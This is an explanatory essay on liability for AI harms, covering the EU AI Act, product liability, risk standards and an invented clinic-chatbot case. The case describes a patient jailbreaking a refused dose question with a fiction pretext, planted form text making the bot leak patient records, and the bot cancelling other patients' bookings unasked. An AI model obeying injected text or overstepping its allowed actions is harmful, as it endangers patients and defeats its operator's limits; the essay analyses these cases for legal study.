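# Intended Use, Misuse and Attack: Who Is Responsible When AI Causes Harm

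## Who is involved, and how law assigns responsibility

The intended use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the purpose its maker states. Misuse is using the system for another purpose or against the rules of use, whether or not the user means any harm. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail or to get past its safeguards. These distinctions matter most after a system has caused harm, when courts, regulators and company lawyers argue about whether the company that built it, the organisation that deployed it or the person who used or attacked it is responsible.

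The outcome of that argument also affects how hard each party tries to prevent the next accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) borrows from the economics of accidents the principle that the loss should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, and that where several parties could each reduce it, a rule that spares one of them gives that party a reason to do too little. It reports that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately applied this principle to AI systems that act over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, calls it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with AI harms, partly because victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice. For now, most disputes fall under law that is much older than AI.

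### From the developer to the injured outsider

A company trains an AI model on a very large body of text and sells access to it over the internet. The company is the model's developer, which the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, calls the "provider". The model can draft letters, write code and answer medical questions, and it isn't defined by any single task. This is roughly what *Article 3* of the Act means by a "general-purpose AI model".

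A business then rents access to the model, connects it to the company website, gives it standing instructions, and perhaps lets it read and change the company calendar. This business is the deployer. A visitor who types a question into the chat window is the user. The system may also affect the booking, money or private files of someone who never opened the website. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls this person the "recipient", though "injured outsider" is plainer. The outsider agreed to no terms and had no chance to be careful.

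Real chains are often longer because a software firm turns the model into a finished product, and authors use different terms for the parties. Reed and colleagues call that firm the "deployer" and an organisation that merely uses the product a "user". The AI Act instead calls the organisation that uses a system under its own authority the deployer. It excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone chatting with a company's website at home has no deployer's duties.

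The developer knows the model's weak spots but not what a given business will do with it. The deployer knows its customers but is often smaller and less technically able than the developer. The user knows their own circumstances best but may not know how the model tends to fail. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party knows everything relevant, and that putting every regulatory obligation on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Deployers have made a similar point. According to AuntMinnie's *MGMA urges HHS to establish guardrails for AI adoption*, the US association of medical practices (MGMA) asked the federal health department for policies that do not shift liability onto practices for technology that others developed.

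### Four routes

Injured people and governments can hold these parties responsible in four main ways, and several may apply to the same accident.

Contracts assign responsibility in advance between the parties who sign them, and developers write their terms so that the business customer bears much of it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and whether a human should review them, and it is responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and caps most claims by either side at the previous twelve months' fees, so a business that spends 200 dollars a month could recover at most 2,400 dollars on such a claim. The cap does not cover indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs when a third party sues. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for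 businesses has a similar cap and requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to any application the customer builds on the service. These clauses divide losses between the two companies but, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, give nothing to the person harmed, though that person may have a separate contract with the deployer.

Negligence is liability for carelessness. An injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that real damage followed. The duty doesn't depend on a contract. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare says a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including outsiders. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done, which some scholars express as a formula. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions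 a version in which conduct is negligent when P × L > B. In the classic reading, P is the probability of harm, L the size of the loss and B the burden of preventing it. Real cases rarely have such clear numbers, but suppose one conversation in 100,000 ends in an injury that costs 500,000 dollars. The expected loss is five dollars a conversation, so a company that refused to pay ten cents a conversation for a filter would look careless.

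In the EU, negligence remains largely a matter of national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier, then withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discussed the gap this left with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* A week later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagreed over bringing AI liability rules back.

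Under strict product liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, counts software as a product, and treats a product as defective when it lacks the safety that people may rightly expect. Its thirteenth recital, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, includes software that runs in the cloud and names AI system providers as manufacturers. The maker cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. In the US, product liability combines tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and contract law, as Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* explains. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that everyone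 in the chain of commerce is liable to the injured person, and that the court lets them settle among themselves who finally pays.

Regulation imposes duties before anyone suffers harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the AI Act divides them among providers of general-purpose models, providers of finished systems, and deployers. Some duties cover only one narrow activity. *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), as archived by AGORA, requires clinics that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information to label those messages as AI-made and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt, as are messages about appointment scheduling. Breaking such a rule leads to enforcement by the regulator, which does not by itself compensate anyone, but the breach can help an injured person in court. Under the EU directive,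 a product is presumed defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the maker has to rebut that presumption.

### A clinic and its chatbot

An invented case shows how the roles and routes combine. A clinic rents a general-purpose chatbot to book appointments on its website. The bot can see and change the calendar and look up patient records. The set-up is realistic. Harrop (2025), in *Sizing up the market for AI chatbots, virtual assistants in medical practices*, reported a poll in which 19% of 375 US medical practices used a chatbot or virtual assistant to communicate with patients. Harrop also described products that write bookings directly into the record system during the chat. Here are five ways this could go wrong.

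| Variant | What happens | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| A | A patient asks for Tuesday. The bot books Thursday. | The patient, who loses a day's work |
| B | A patient asks in good faith how much of a drug to take. The bot gives a wrong dose, and the patient takes it. | The patient |
| C | The bot refuses the same request. The patient says it is for a short story, gets the wrong dose, and takes it. | The patient |
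| D | A stranger plants text in a form that the bot reads. The text makes the bot send out patient records. | Patients who may never have used the bot |
| E | A patient asks for the earliest possible slot. The bot, unasked, cancels other patients to free one. | The patients who lose their appointments |

The wrong booking (A) looks easy to label because the patient used the bot for the job the clinic gave it, and the bot did that job badly. The planted text (D) looks just as easy, since the stranger meant to make the system fail and had no honest reason to write it.

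The good-faith dose question (B) is harder. The clinic meant the bot for bookings, and the developer may also rule the use out. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so the patient has probably gone outside it. But the patient was using the clinic's own assistant on its website, and Harrop's list of what such assistants already do includes symptom triage and refill requests. Asking a chatbot about health is also common. Healthcare Guys' *How patients are using AI to find healthcare providers in 2026* (2026) cites a West Health and Gallup survey of 5,660 US adults, in which roughly one in four had used AI for health information or advice in the past 30 days. Calling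 the patient a misuser is defensible, but it does little to settle whether the clinic or the developer should have foreseen the question. Under California's labelling rule, the booking needs no disclaimer, but an answer about the patient's own treatment very likely does.

In variant C, the patient knows the bot has refused and deliberately gets round the refusal by claiming to be writing a short story. This fits the definition of an attack, but the patient is the same person with the same need as in variant B, and only their own body is at risk. The strength of the safeguard also matters. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that developers will argue that a jailbreak, meaning a user's attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions, breaks the chain of causation between their conduct and the harm. It would allow that defence only against sophisticated attempts, so that developers with weak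 safeguards could not rely on it. Claiming to be writing fiction is among the least sophisticated kinds of jailbreak.

The cancelled appointments (E) fit none of the labels well, because the labels describe what people do, and no person chose to cancel anything. The patient made a normal request and the clinic gave the bot normal access. Reed and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which the human sets the goal and the system picks the means. OpenAI's service terms make whoever uses its agent features responsible for the actions those features take on their behalf. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) suggests that courts could instead extend to AI agents the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work.

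### Why the label does not settle who pays

The patient with the wrong booking did nothing wrong but may still recover very little. The EU directive compensates death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. It does not cover a lost day's pay unless the loss results from one of those harms. Negligence law gives its fullest protection to people's bodies and property. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen the duty of care to economic and emotional injury, but only where a model behaves much as a person committing a serious wrong would. A booking error hardly qualifies, so the patient's remaining claim would rest on whatever the clinic promised. If the delay lets an illness get worse, the patient has a physical injury and a much stronger claim.

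The attacker is the obvious person to blame for the leaked records, but may well never be found. Under the EU directive, a maker can still be liable when a third party's act helped cause the damage, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. The developer therefore could not avoid liability just because there was an attack, but it might avoid it because of the type of loss. A leak neither destroys nor corrupts data, so an affected patient would have to show another kind of harm, such as medically recognised psychological harm. Data-protection law, which the directive leaves unchanged, may serve these patients better.

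The dose cases face a different obstacle. The directive's recital excludes information from the meaning of "product", so a court would have to decide whether a wrong dose is faulty software or only faulty content. If the claim survives, the patient's own fault may reduce the compensation, and a patient who tricked the bot is more at fault than one who simply asked. The contract between the developer and its customer can then shift the cost again. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer indemnifies the developer for claims over breaches of the usage policy by the customer's users. The policy lists permitted and forbidden uses. If the short story counts as a breach and the patient sues the developer, the clinic could end up paying even though it neither tricked the bot nor built the safeguard.

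Some legislators have stopped relying on labels to assign responsibility. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions requires courts in certain discrimination cases to divide fault between developers and deployers based on how much each contributed.

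## How risk frameworks separate use, misuse and attack

Engineers and regulators write standards and risk frameworks that list the ways a product could hurt someone, so that somebody plans for each of them. Most of these documents are voluntary and none determines who pays for harm, but a judge who wants to know what a careful maker would have done can look at what the maker's industry had agreed to plan for.

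The lists don't match because they are based on different tests. The test may be whether a person's actions fit the maker's stated purpose, what the person meant to do, whether they broke a rule, or which technique they used. The patient in variant C, who tricks the clinic's chatbot into giving a drug dose, gets a different label depending on which test a framework uses.

### Medical devices and cars

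Makers of medical devices work with two international standards that classify the same behaviour differently. The usability standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), IEC 62366-1 (*Medical devices*, 2015), divides use into normal and abnormal, and normal use includes errors as well as correct use. According to the trade website MedDeviceGuide, a use error is something the user does or fails to do that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. A nurse who puts the decimal point in the wrong place on an infusion pump is therefore still using the pump normally, and the manufacturer has to assess and reduce that risk. The standard's process does not assess or reduce the risks of abnormal use.

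IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the amended edition, defines abnormal use as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and is beyond any further reasonable means of controlling the risk through the device's user interface. Its examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. The Johner Institute, which writes guidance for device makers, finds the condition about control puzzling and notes that the committees never explained it. But the condition matters for responsibility, because behaviour counts as abnormal only once the manufacturer has done what it reasonably could with the interface. A manufacturer therefore cannot prove that it did enough by calling the behaviour abnormal use.

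ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) risk-management standard for medical devices, distinguishes intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) introduced a definition of the second term. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a glossary entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), defines the term as use that the manufacturer did not intend "but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The notes to the definition say that the users can be lay or professional and that the misuse can be intentional. Manufacturers must document foreseeable misuse alongside the intended use and analyse the risks of both.

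The Johner Institute gives the example of a family that shares one lancet for blood-sugar tests, although the instructions limit each lancet to a single use. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to plan for this misuse, but IEC 62366-1 does not, because the family knowingly ignores the instructions. Neither standard requires the manufacturer to plan for a surgeon who uses a general-purpose disposable scalpel for experimental brain surgery. The Institute would also treat any misuse that has happened once as foreseeable. That rule is workable for lancets, but it would make almost any misuse of a chatbot with millions of users foreseeable.

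ISO 21448, a standard for cars that partly drive themselves, deals with danger that arises although nothing has broken, for instance because the software fails to recognise a stop sign. It defines misuse as "usage in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider" (ISO, 2022). The notes exclude deliberate changes to the system and any use meant to cause harm, and they list overconfidence in the system as one cause of misuse. Misuse can be direct, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in town and the car misses a stop sign, or indirect, as when a driver who should be watching falls asleep. The sleeping driver doesn't cause the car's error but can't correct it.

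ISO gives the example of a car with a motorway assistant that the driver must supervise and a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. An accident happens only if the car takes a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and the camera fails to detect the inattention in time. ISO counts the wrong path and the camera's failure as insufficiencies of the car, so the maker has fallen short even though the driver misused the system.

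The standard requires makers to look for foreseeable misuse, change the design where needed and monitor for problems once the cars are on the road. It does not cover cybersecurity threats, which ISO assigns to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, or deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls "feature abuse". The catalogue entry, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), lists the standard as due for revision.

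### Frameworks written for AI

The best-known US framework, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not sharply separate use, misuse and attack. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It recommends documenting a system's intended purposes and anticipating the risks of use beyond them, and it treats resistance to abuse and misuse as part of a system's resilience. NIST is now revising the framework, and the White House has told the institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

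NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is much more precise and sorts attacks by technique and by the attacker's goal. For systems that generate text or images, it lists four goals: making the system unavailable, corrupting what it does, extracting private data, and "misuse enablement", which means getting around restrictions the owner or deployer has placed on the system. A user who does this by talking to the model carries out a direct prompting attack, a class that includes jailbreaks. An outsider who hides instructions in material the system will read carries out an indirect prompt injection. Neither class depends on whether the person means to harm anyone.

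A draft of the next edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), appeared on 9 November 2026. It still classifies attacks by method, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on attacks against AI agents, and comments close on 18 December (NIST, 2026). NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI. The taxonomy describes countermeasures but does not require anyone to adopt them. NIST intends it as a common vocabulary for other standards.

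NIST's guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, sets out voluntary duties. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers only the risk that people will deliberately use powerful general-purpose models to harm public safety or national security. Its examples include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who did not consent. A footnote excludes accidents. This meaning of "misuse" hardly overlaps with the one in ISO's car standard, which excludes anyone who intends harm, while the NIST guidance excludes nearly everyone else.

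The Institute also separates unauthorised access from unauthorised use. Unauthorised access is a break-in, such as a thief copying the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Unauthorised use means that someone with legitimate access abuses it, and the Institute's examples are jailbreaking a model and violating its terms of service. Under the guidance, a customer's breach of the terms therefore doesn't excuse the developer.

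The developer has seven objectives: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor and respond after release, and publish how it does this. Before training starts, the developer should write a "threat profile" for each danger, describing who might misuse the model, which steps that person would need to complete, where the model would help, and what harm would follow. It should then estimate how much the model adds to what such a person could already do with existing tools. If no available safeguard is good enough, the Institute suggests that delaying development may be appropriate.

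The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by their source. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on society, such as those on jobs and human autonomy. The report has no separate heading for well-meaning people who use a system for the wrong job. It doesn't assign duties for each category because it assesses evidence for governments.

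Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, use four categories in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper about AI as capable as skilled humans across most mental work:

- In misuse, the user intentionally instructs the system to take actions that cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
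- In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend.
- Structural risks arise from interactions among several people, organisations or systems, where no change to one person's behaviour or one system's design would have prevented the harm.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and notes that these categories can overlap and do not cover everything. Its technical plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, it proposes that developers keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors through security, access limits, monitoring and training the model to refuse. For mistakes, it relies mostly on ordinary engineering practice such as testing.

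The structural category answers an objection that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe raised in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Lawfare, 2019). They argued that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved, and away from the conditions that made that last step before the harm likely. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's sensors had detected her, but engineers under pressure to show progress had disabled the emergency braking. Calling her death an accident is correct but leaves out why the braking was disabled, which is the most useful thing to know about it.

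The objection is sound as advice on prevention, but it is harder to use in a liability case because no one can sue competitive pressure. A court can still take the objection into account indirectly by asking whether a reasonable company would have given in to the pressure. In the Uber example, that question shifts attention from the car to the people who ran the project.

### The clinic's five accidents in four frameworks

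Nobody wrote these documents with a booking chatbot in mind, so the table applies their definitions by analogy.

| Variant | ISO 21448 (cars) | Vassilev and colleagues (attacks) | International AI Safety Report | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong booking | Shortcoming of the system | No attack | Malfunction | Mistake |
| B. Dose question in good faith | Direct misuse | No attack | Malfunction | Mistake |
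| C. Dose obtained with a short story | Probably feature abuse, so outside the standard | Jailbreak | No clear fit | Misuse or mistake |
| D. Planted text leaks records | Cybersecurity threat, so outside the standard | Indirect prompt injection | Malicious use | Misuse, if the stranger counts as a user |
| E. Other patients' slots cancelled | Shortcoming of the system | No attack | Malfunction | Mistake or misalignment |

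The wrong booking is the only case that every framework treats the same way. When a patient asks about a dose in good faith, only the car standard calls this misuse, because it compares use with what the maker intended. The label implies little blame, since foreseeable direct misuse is one of the conditions the maker has to design for, and the clinic and the developer would still have to plan for such questions. The result also depends on how the clinic describes the bot's purpose. If the clinic advertised "help with your care", the same question might count as intended use.

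The frameworks disagree most about the patient who uses a short story to jailbreak the bot. The attack taxonomy puts the patient in the same class as someone who uses the same trick to get a bomb recipe, because the technique is the same. ISO 14971 would probably keep the case on the maker's list of foreseeable misuse, because it includes intentional misuse that is predictable, and a patient who wants an answer about medicine will predictably try again. Under DeepMind's definition, the patient has misused the bot if "intentionally" covers only the instruction, but the bot has made a mistake if it covers the harm as well. Shah and colleagues treat the user in misuse cases as an adversary, which favours the second reading. The jailbreak is unauthorised use under AI 800-1, but that guidance is about deliberate harm to the public, and nobody intended any.

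All four recognise the planted text as hostile, but they differ on who is responsible for dealing with it. The car standard assigns it to security engineers. DeepMind's definition fits awkwardly because it concerns the user, and the stranger who planted the text never properly used the bot. The taxonomy was built for this case and separates the attacker from the user, who may be a victim.

Whether the cancelled appointments count as a mistake or as misalignment in DeepMind's terms depends on what the bot "knew", which a court would struggle to establish from a log file. A newer US term, "control incident", avoids this problem. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the operator's explicit or implicit limits. "Uninstructed"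 means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The cancellations fit this definition if the clinic's unstated policy was that the bot should leave other people's bookings alone. However, the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and a booking bot is a modest example.

Better labels for AI incidents have not yet led to agreement about who is responsible for what. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, more than 400 participants discussed incidents including attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify.

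### When severe misuse becomes the developer's job

European regulators and the leading developers have gone further than the general frameworks on the worst harms. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives those providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The first three mostly concern what people might deliberately do with the model.

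The code requires safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, so a provider cannot meet these commitments with a usage policy that forbids weapons work. The provider must also decide who inside the company is responsible for the risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by the European Commission, explains that providers must assign four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

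Developers' own safety frameworks work similarly. A company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and defined "severe harm" as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The catastrophes the framework must address include a model giving expert-level help with a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

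This reverses the order found in the car and usability standards, where the maker's duties shrink as the user's intentions get worse. A practical reason is that someone planning a mass killing will ignore a usage policy and could never compensate the victims, while the developer can refuse requests, watch for warning signs and withdraw access. The developer's control is limited, though. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that most such harms also need materials, equipment and steps in the physical world, that safeguards are often brittle, and that a developer who has released a model's weights can do very little to take them back. Its guidance does not guarantee against misuse, and a single successful misuse would not by itself prove that the developer had managed the risk badly.

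The thresholds are also so high that one patient's wrong dose, a batch of leaked records or a morning of cancelled appointments falls far below them. In such cases, the developer's position still depends on its stated purpose, its terms and the ordinary law of liability.

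## Intended purpose: who decides what a system is for

For harms below those thresholds, EU law relies heavily on how the provider describes its system. Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

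Only the provider's intention counts, so a deployer cannot widen the purpose by wanting the system to do more. A purpose is narrower than a task because it includes the context and conditions of use. A tool meant to sort X-rays for a radiologist to review isn't also meant to sort them unsupervised in a pharmacy. The provider's intention is judged by its documents and statements, including the manual and sales representatives' promises, not by its private hopes. Buyers may not see all the evidence, though, since the technical documentation is mainly for the authorities.

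Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that does not accord with the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The misuse doesn't have to be likely, as long as it could result from behaviour the provider could reasonably expect. Motive is irrelevant, so deliberately ignoring the manual can still be foreseeable misuse. The definition also covers interaction with other systems, expressly including other AI systems, whereas the definition in the medical-device standard ISO 14971 refers only to human behaviour.

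Recital 65, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, uses the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour", which also appears in ISO 14971. The phrase sounds narrower than "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider could argue for the narrower reading. But recitals only help courts interpret the articles and cannot override them.

### What depends on the definitions

The intended purpose matters most in deciding whether a system counts as "high-risk", the category with the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into this category. The system may be a product, or the safety component of a product, for which EU product law already requires an outside inspection, as it does for many medical devices. Alternatively, the provider may intend it for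 a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. Under the Act's own wording, foreseeable misuse doesn't affect this classification and matters only once the intended purpose has made the system high-risk. A provider whose chatbot is not high-risk therefore has no duty under these rules to plan for misuse, even if it happens every day.

For high-risk systems, *Article 9* of the Act requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, estimates the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, evaluates any other risks that emerge after release, and adopts measures. The step on measures refers back only to the risks of intended use. Read literally, this step would leave the provider to estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse but not reduce them. However, a later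 paragraph of the same article requires the provider to reduce the risks it has "identified and evaluated" as far as is technically feasible, and Recital 65 also calls for measures against foreseeable misuse.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. The article requires testing to show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, but sets no equivalent test for misuse. Recital 65 adds that providers should not have to train the system further to deal with foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so. This is a large concession for language models, because further training is one of the main ways to make them refuse requests.

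Article 13 requires instructions that state the intended purpose and warn deployers of circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively in intended use and foreseeable misuse. The overseers must be able to override an output, stop the system and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much.

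Some tools rank job applicants for a recruiter to review. A recruiter with 900 applications will predictably reject the bottom half unread. The tool's provider has to estimate that risk, warn about it in the instructions, and give the recruiter a workable way to check the ranking.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, left both definitions unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

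### The medical-device precedents

The Act's definition closely follows the one in EU medical-device law, where the manufacturer's intended purpose helps determine which products need certification. Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union show how much the manufacturer's intention matters, and a third, from 2026, limits its influence.

The 2012 case *Brain Products* concerned ActiveTwo, a device from the Dutch company BioSemi that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study cognition, and BioSemi had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment. A competitor argued that it needed certification anyway, because doctors often take the same measurements. Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012) reports that the EU's Court of Justice disagreed and held that a product falls outside the medical-device directive if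 its manufacturer does not intend it for a medical purpose.

The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had suggested an exception for products that are solely medical by nature. According to William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices*, he thought these should count as medical devices even if the manufacturer does not describe them that way. A commentary in Hospital Pharmacy Europe welcomed the judgment, since a literal reading of the directive could have covered toothbrushes and false nails, but noted that it was not yet clear how the Court would treat solely medical products that are not described as medical devices.

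*Snitem*, decided in 2017, applied the same reasoning to software that helps doctors prescribe. Taylor Wessing (2018) explains that the Court set two conditions, one about the software's objective and one about its action. To meet the first, the manufacturer must intend a specifically medical purpose, so use in a medical setting is not enough. To meet the second, the software does not have to act directly on the body. A program that uses a patient's own data to detect excessive doses or dangerous drug combinations can therefore qualify as a medical device. The Court also assessed the software function by function. Bird & Bird's *Software as medical device* quotes the Court as saying that the program is a medical device "in respect of that function", which leaves open whether its other functions qualify.

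The 2026 case *Diagramm Halbach* concerned blank patient wristbands for hospitals. According to Bird & Bird's *Is your healthcare AI tool a medical device*, the manufacturer argued that they improved patient safety by helping staff identify patients correctly. The Court held that they were not medical devices, because a product must be objectively capable of serving a medical purpose as well as intended for one. The law firm Osborne Clarke adds that the manufacturer's information must be read from the recipient's point of view and cannot by itself "fix" the intended purpose. That principle could also count against a manufacturer that claims too little. But because the Court requires both intention and capability, a capable product that is not intended for a medical purpose still seems to fall outside the law.

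US law accepts a wider range of evidence. Under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rule 21 CFR 801.4, a device's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labelling. Labels, advertising and sales talk can show that intent, as can the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

Off-label use is the hard case for this rule. A doctor may lawfully use an approved device in a way the FDA has not approved, and the manufacturer often knows that many do. If knowledge were the same as intent, the manufacturer would be breaking the law because of doctors' decisions. In 2021 the FDA amended the rule to clarify that such knowledge alone does not establish intent, though the company's own conduct still can. In *United States v. Facteau* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of two executives over a sinus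 device that the FDA had cleared for use with saline. Prosecutors argued that the company had designed and promoted it to deliver a steroid.

The off-label rule does not fit chatbots well. It protects companies whose device may already be sold lawfully for some medical use, and it assumes that a health professional decides to depart from the label. Neither condition is met when a patient asks a general-purpose chatbot about a dose.

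### A system with no single purpose

BioSemi could describe its device's purpose in a sentence, but the provider of a general-purpose system cannot. The AI Act defines such a system by its capability "to serve a variety of purposes", but classifies it as high-risk based on what its provider intends.

In a January 2025 MLex article, later published by CEE Legal Matters as *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance argued that not preventing a use is different from designing a system for it. On that view, most of the responsibility for a high-risk use should pass to the deployer. Regulators might answer that a provider whose usage policy permits a high-risk use has accepted that use as a function of the system. They could also cite the Act's market surveillance rules, which specifically address general-purpose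 systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose.

The article also raised a case that neither side could settle. If OpenAI barred customers from screening CVs with ChatGPT but made an exception for a few valuable clients, the exception might make all of ChatGPT high-risk, or only the version those clients use. Treating the versions as separate systems seems more proportionate, since otherwise all other customers would take on duties because of a deal they had no part in. It also resembles the function-by-function approach in *Snitem*. Some providers had avoided the problem by forbidding all high-risk uses in their licences.

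### The Commission's draft answer

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Paragraph 10 repeats the definition of intended purpose and adds that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside it. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe the system's functions and intended use unambiguously, including each context of use. Paragraph 12 applies this to general-purpose systems and is much more demanding.

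Suppose a company sells a chatbot as an assistant for any office task, and its materials do not mention hiring. Under paragraph 12, the chatbot's intended purpose would also cover high-risk uses, particularly those that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given its capabilities. Screening job applicants is an obvious example, so the chatbot would be high-risk. Suppose the company then forbids screening in its terms of service, but its website still shows a manager ranking CVs with the chatbot. The exclusion would fail, because the draft does not accept a bare statement in the terms when the provider's examples or marketing promote the use. To stay out of the high-risk category, the company would have to exclude screening clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

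Whether a foreseeable use falls within the intended purpose now depends on what the provider has written. If the provider has consistently excluded the use, it is misuse, outside the intended purpose. If the provider has promised everything without excluding any use, the fact that a use was foreseeable helps bring it within the intended purpose.

A provider could object that Article 3(12) covers only uses "specified" in its materials, and that a use they don't mention is not specified. The Commission could reply that "any office task" specifies every office use. The *Diagramm Halbach* ruling supports the Commission somewhat, because a customer who reads "any office task" would reasonably think hiring is included. According to the draft, the guidelines are not binding and only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

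In practice the Commission's view will carry more weight than that suggests. Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities. The amendment in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Commission's AI Office sole power to supervise most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. When a developer sells its own chatbot to the public, the Commission will therefore usually enforce the guidelines it wrote. AI in regulated products such as medical devices is one exception.

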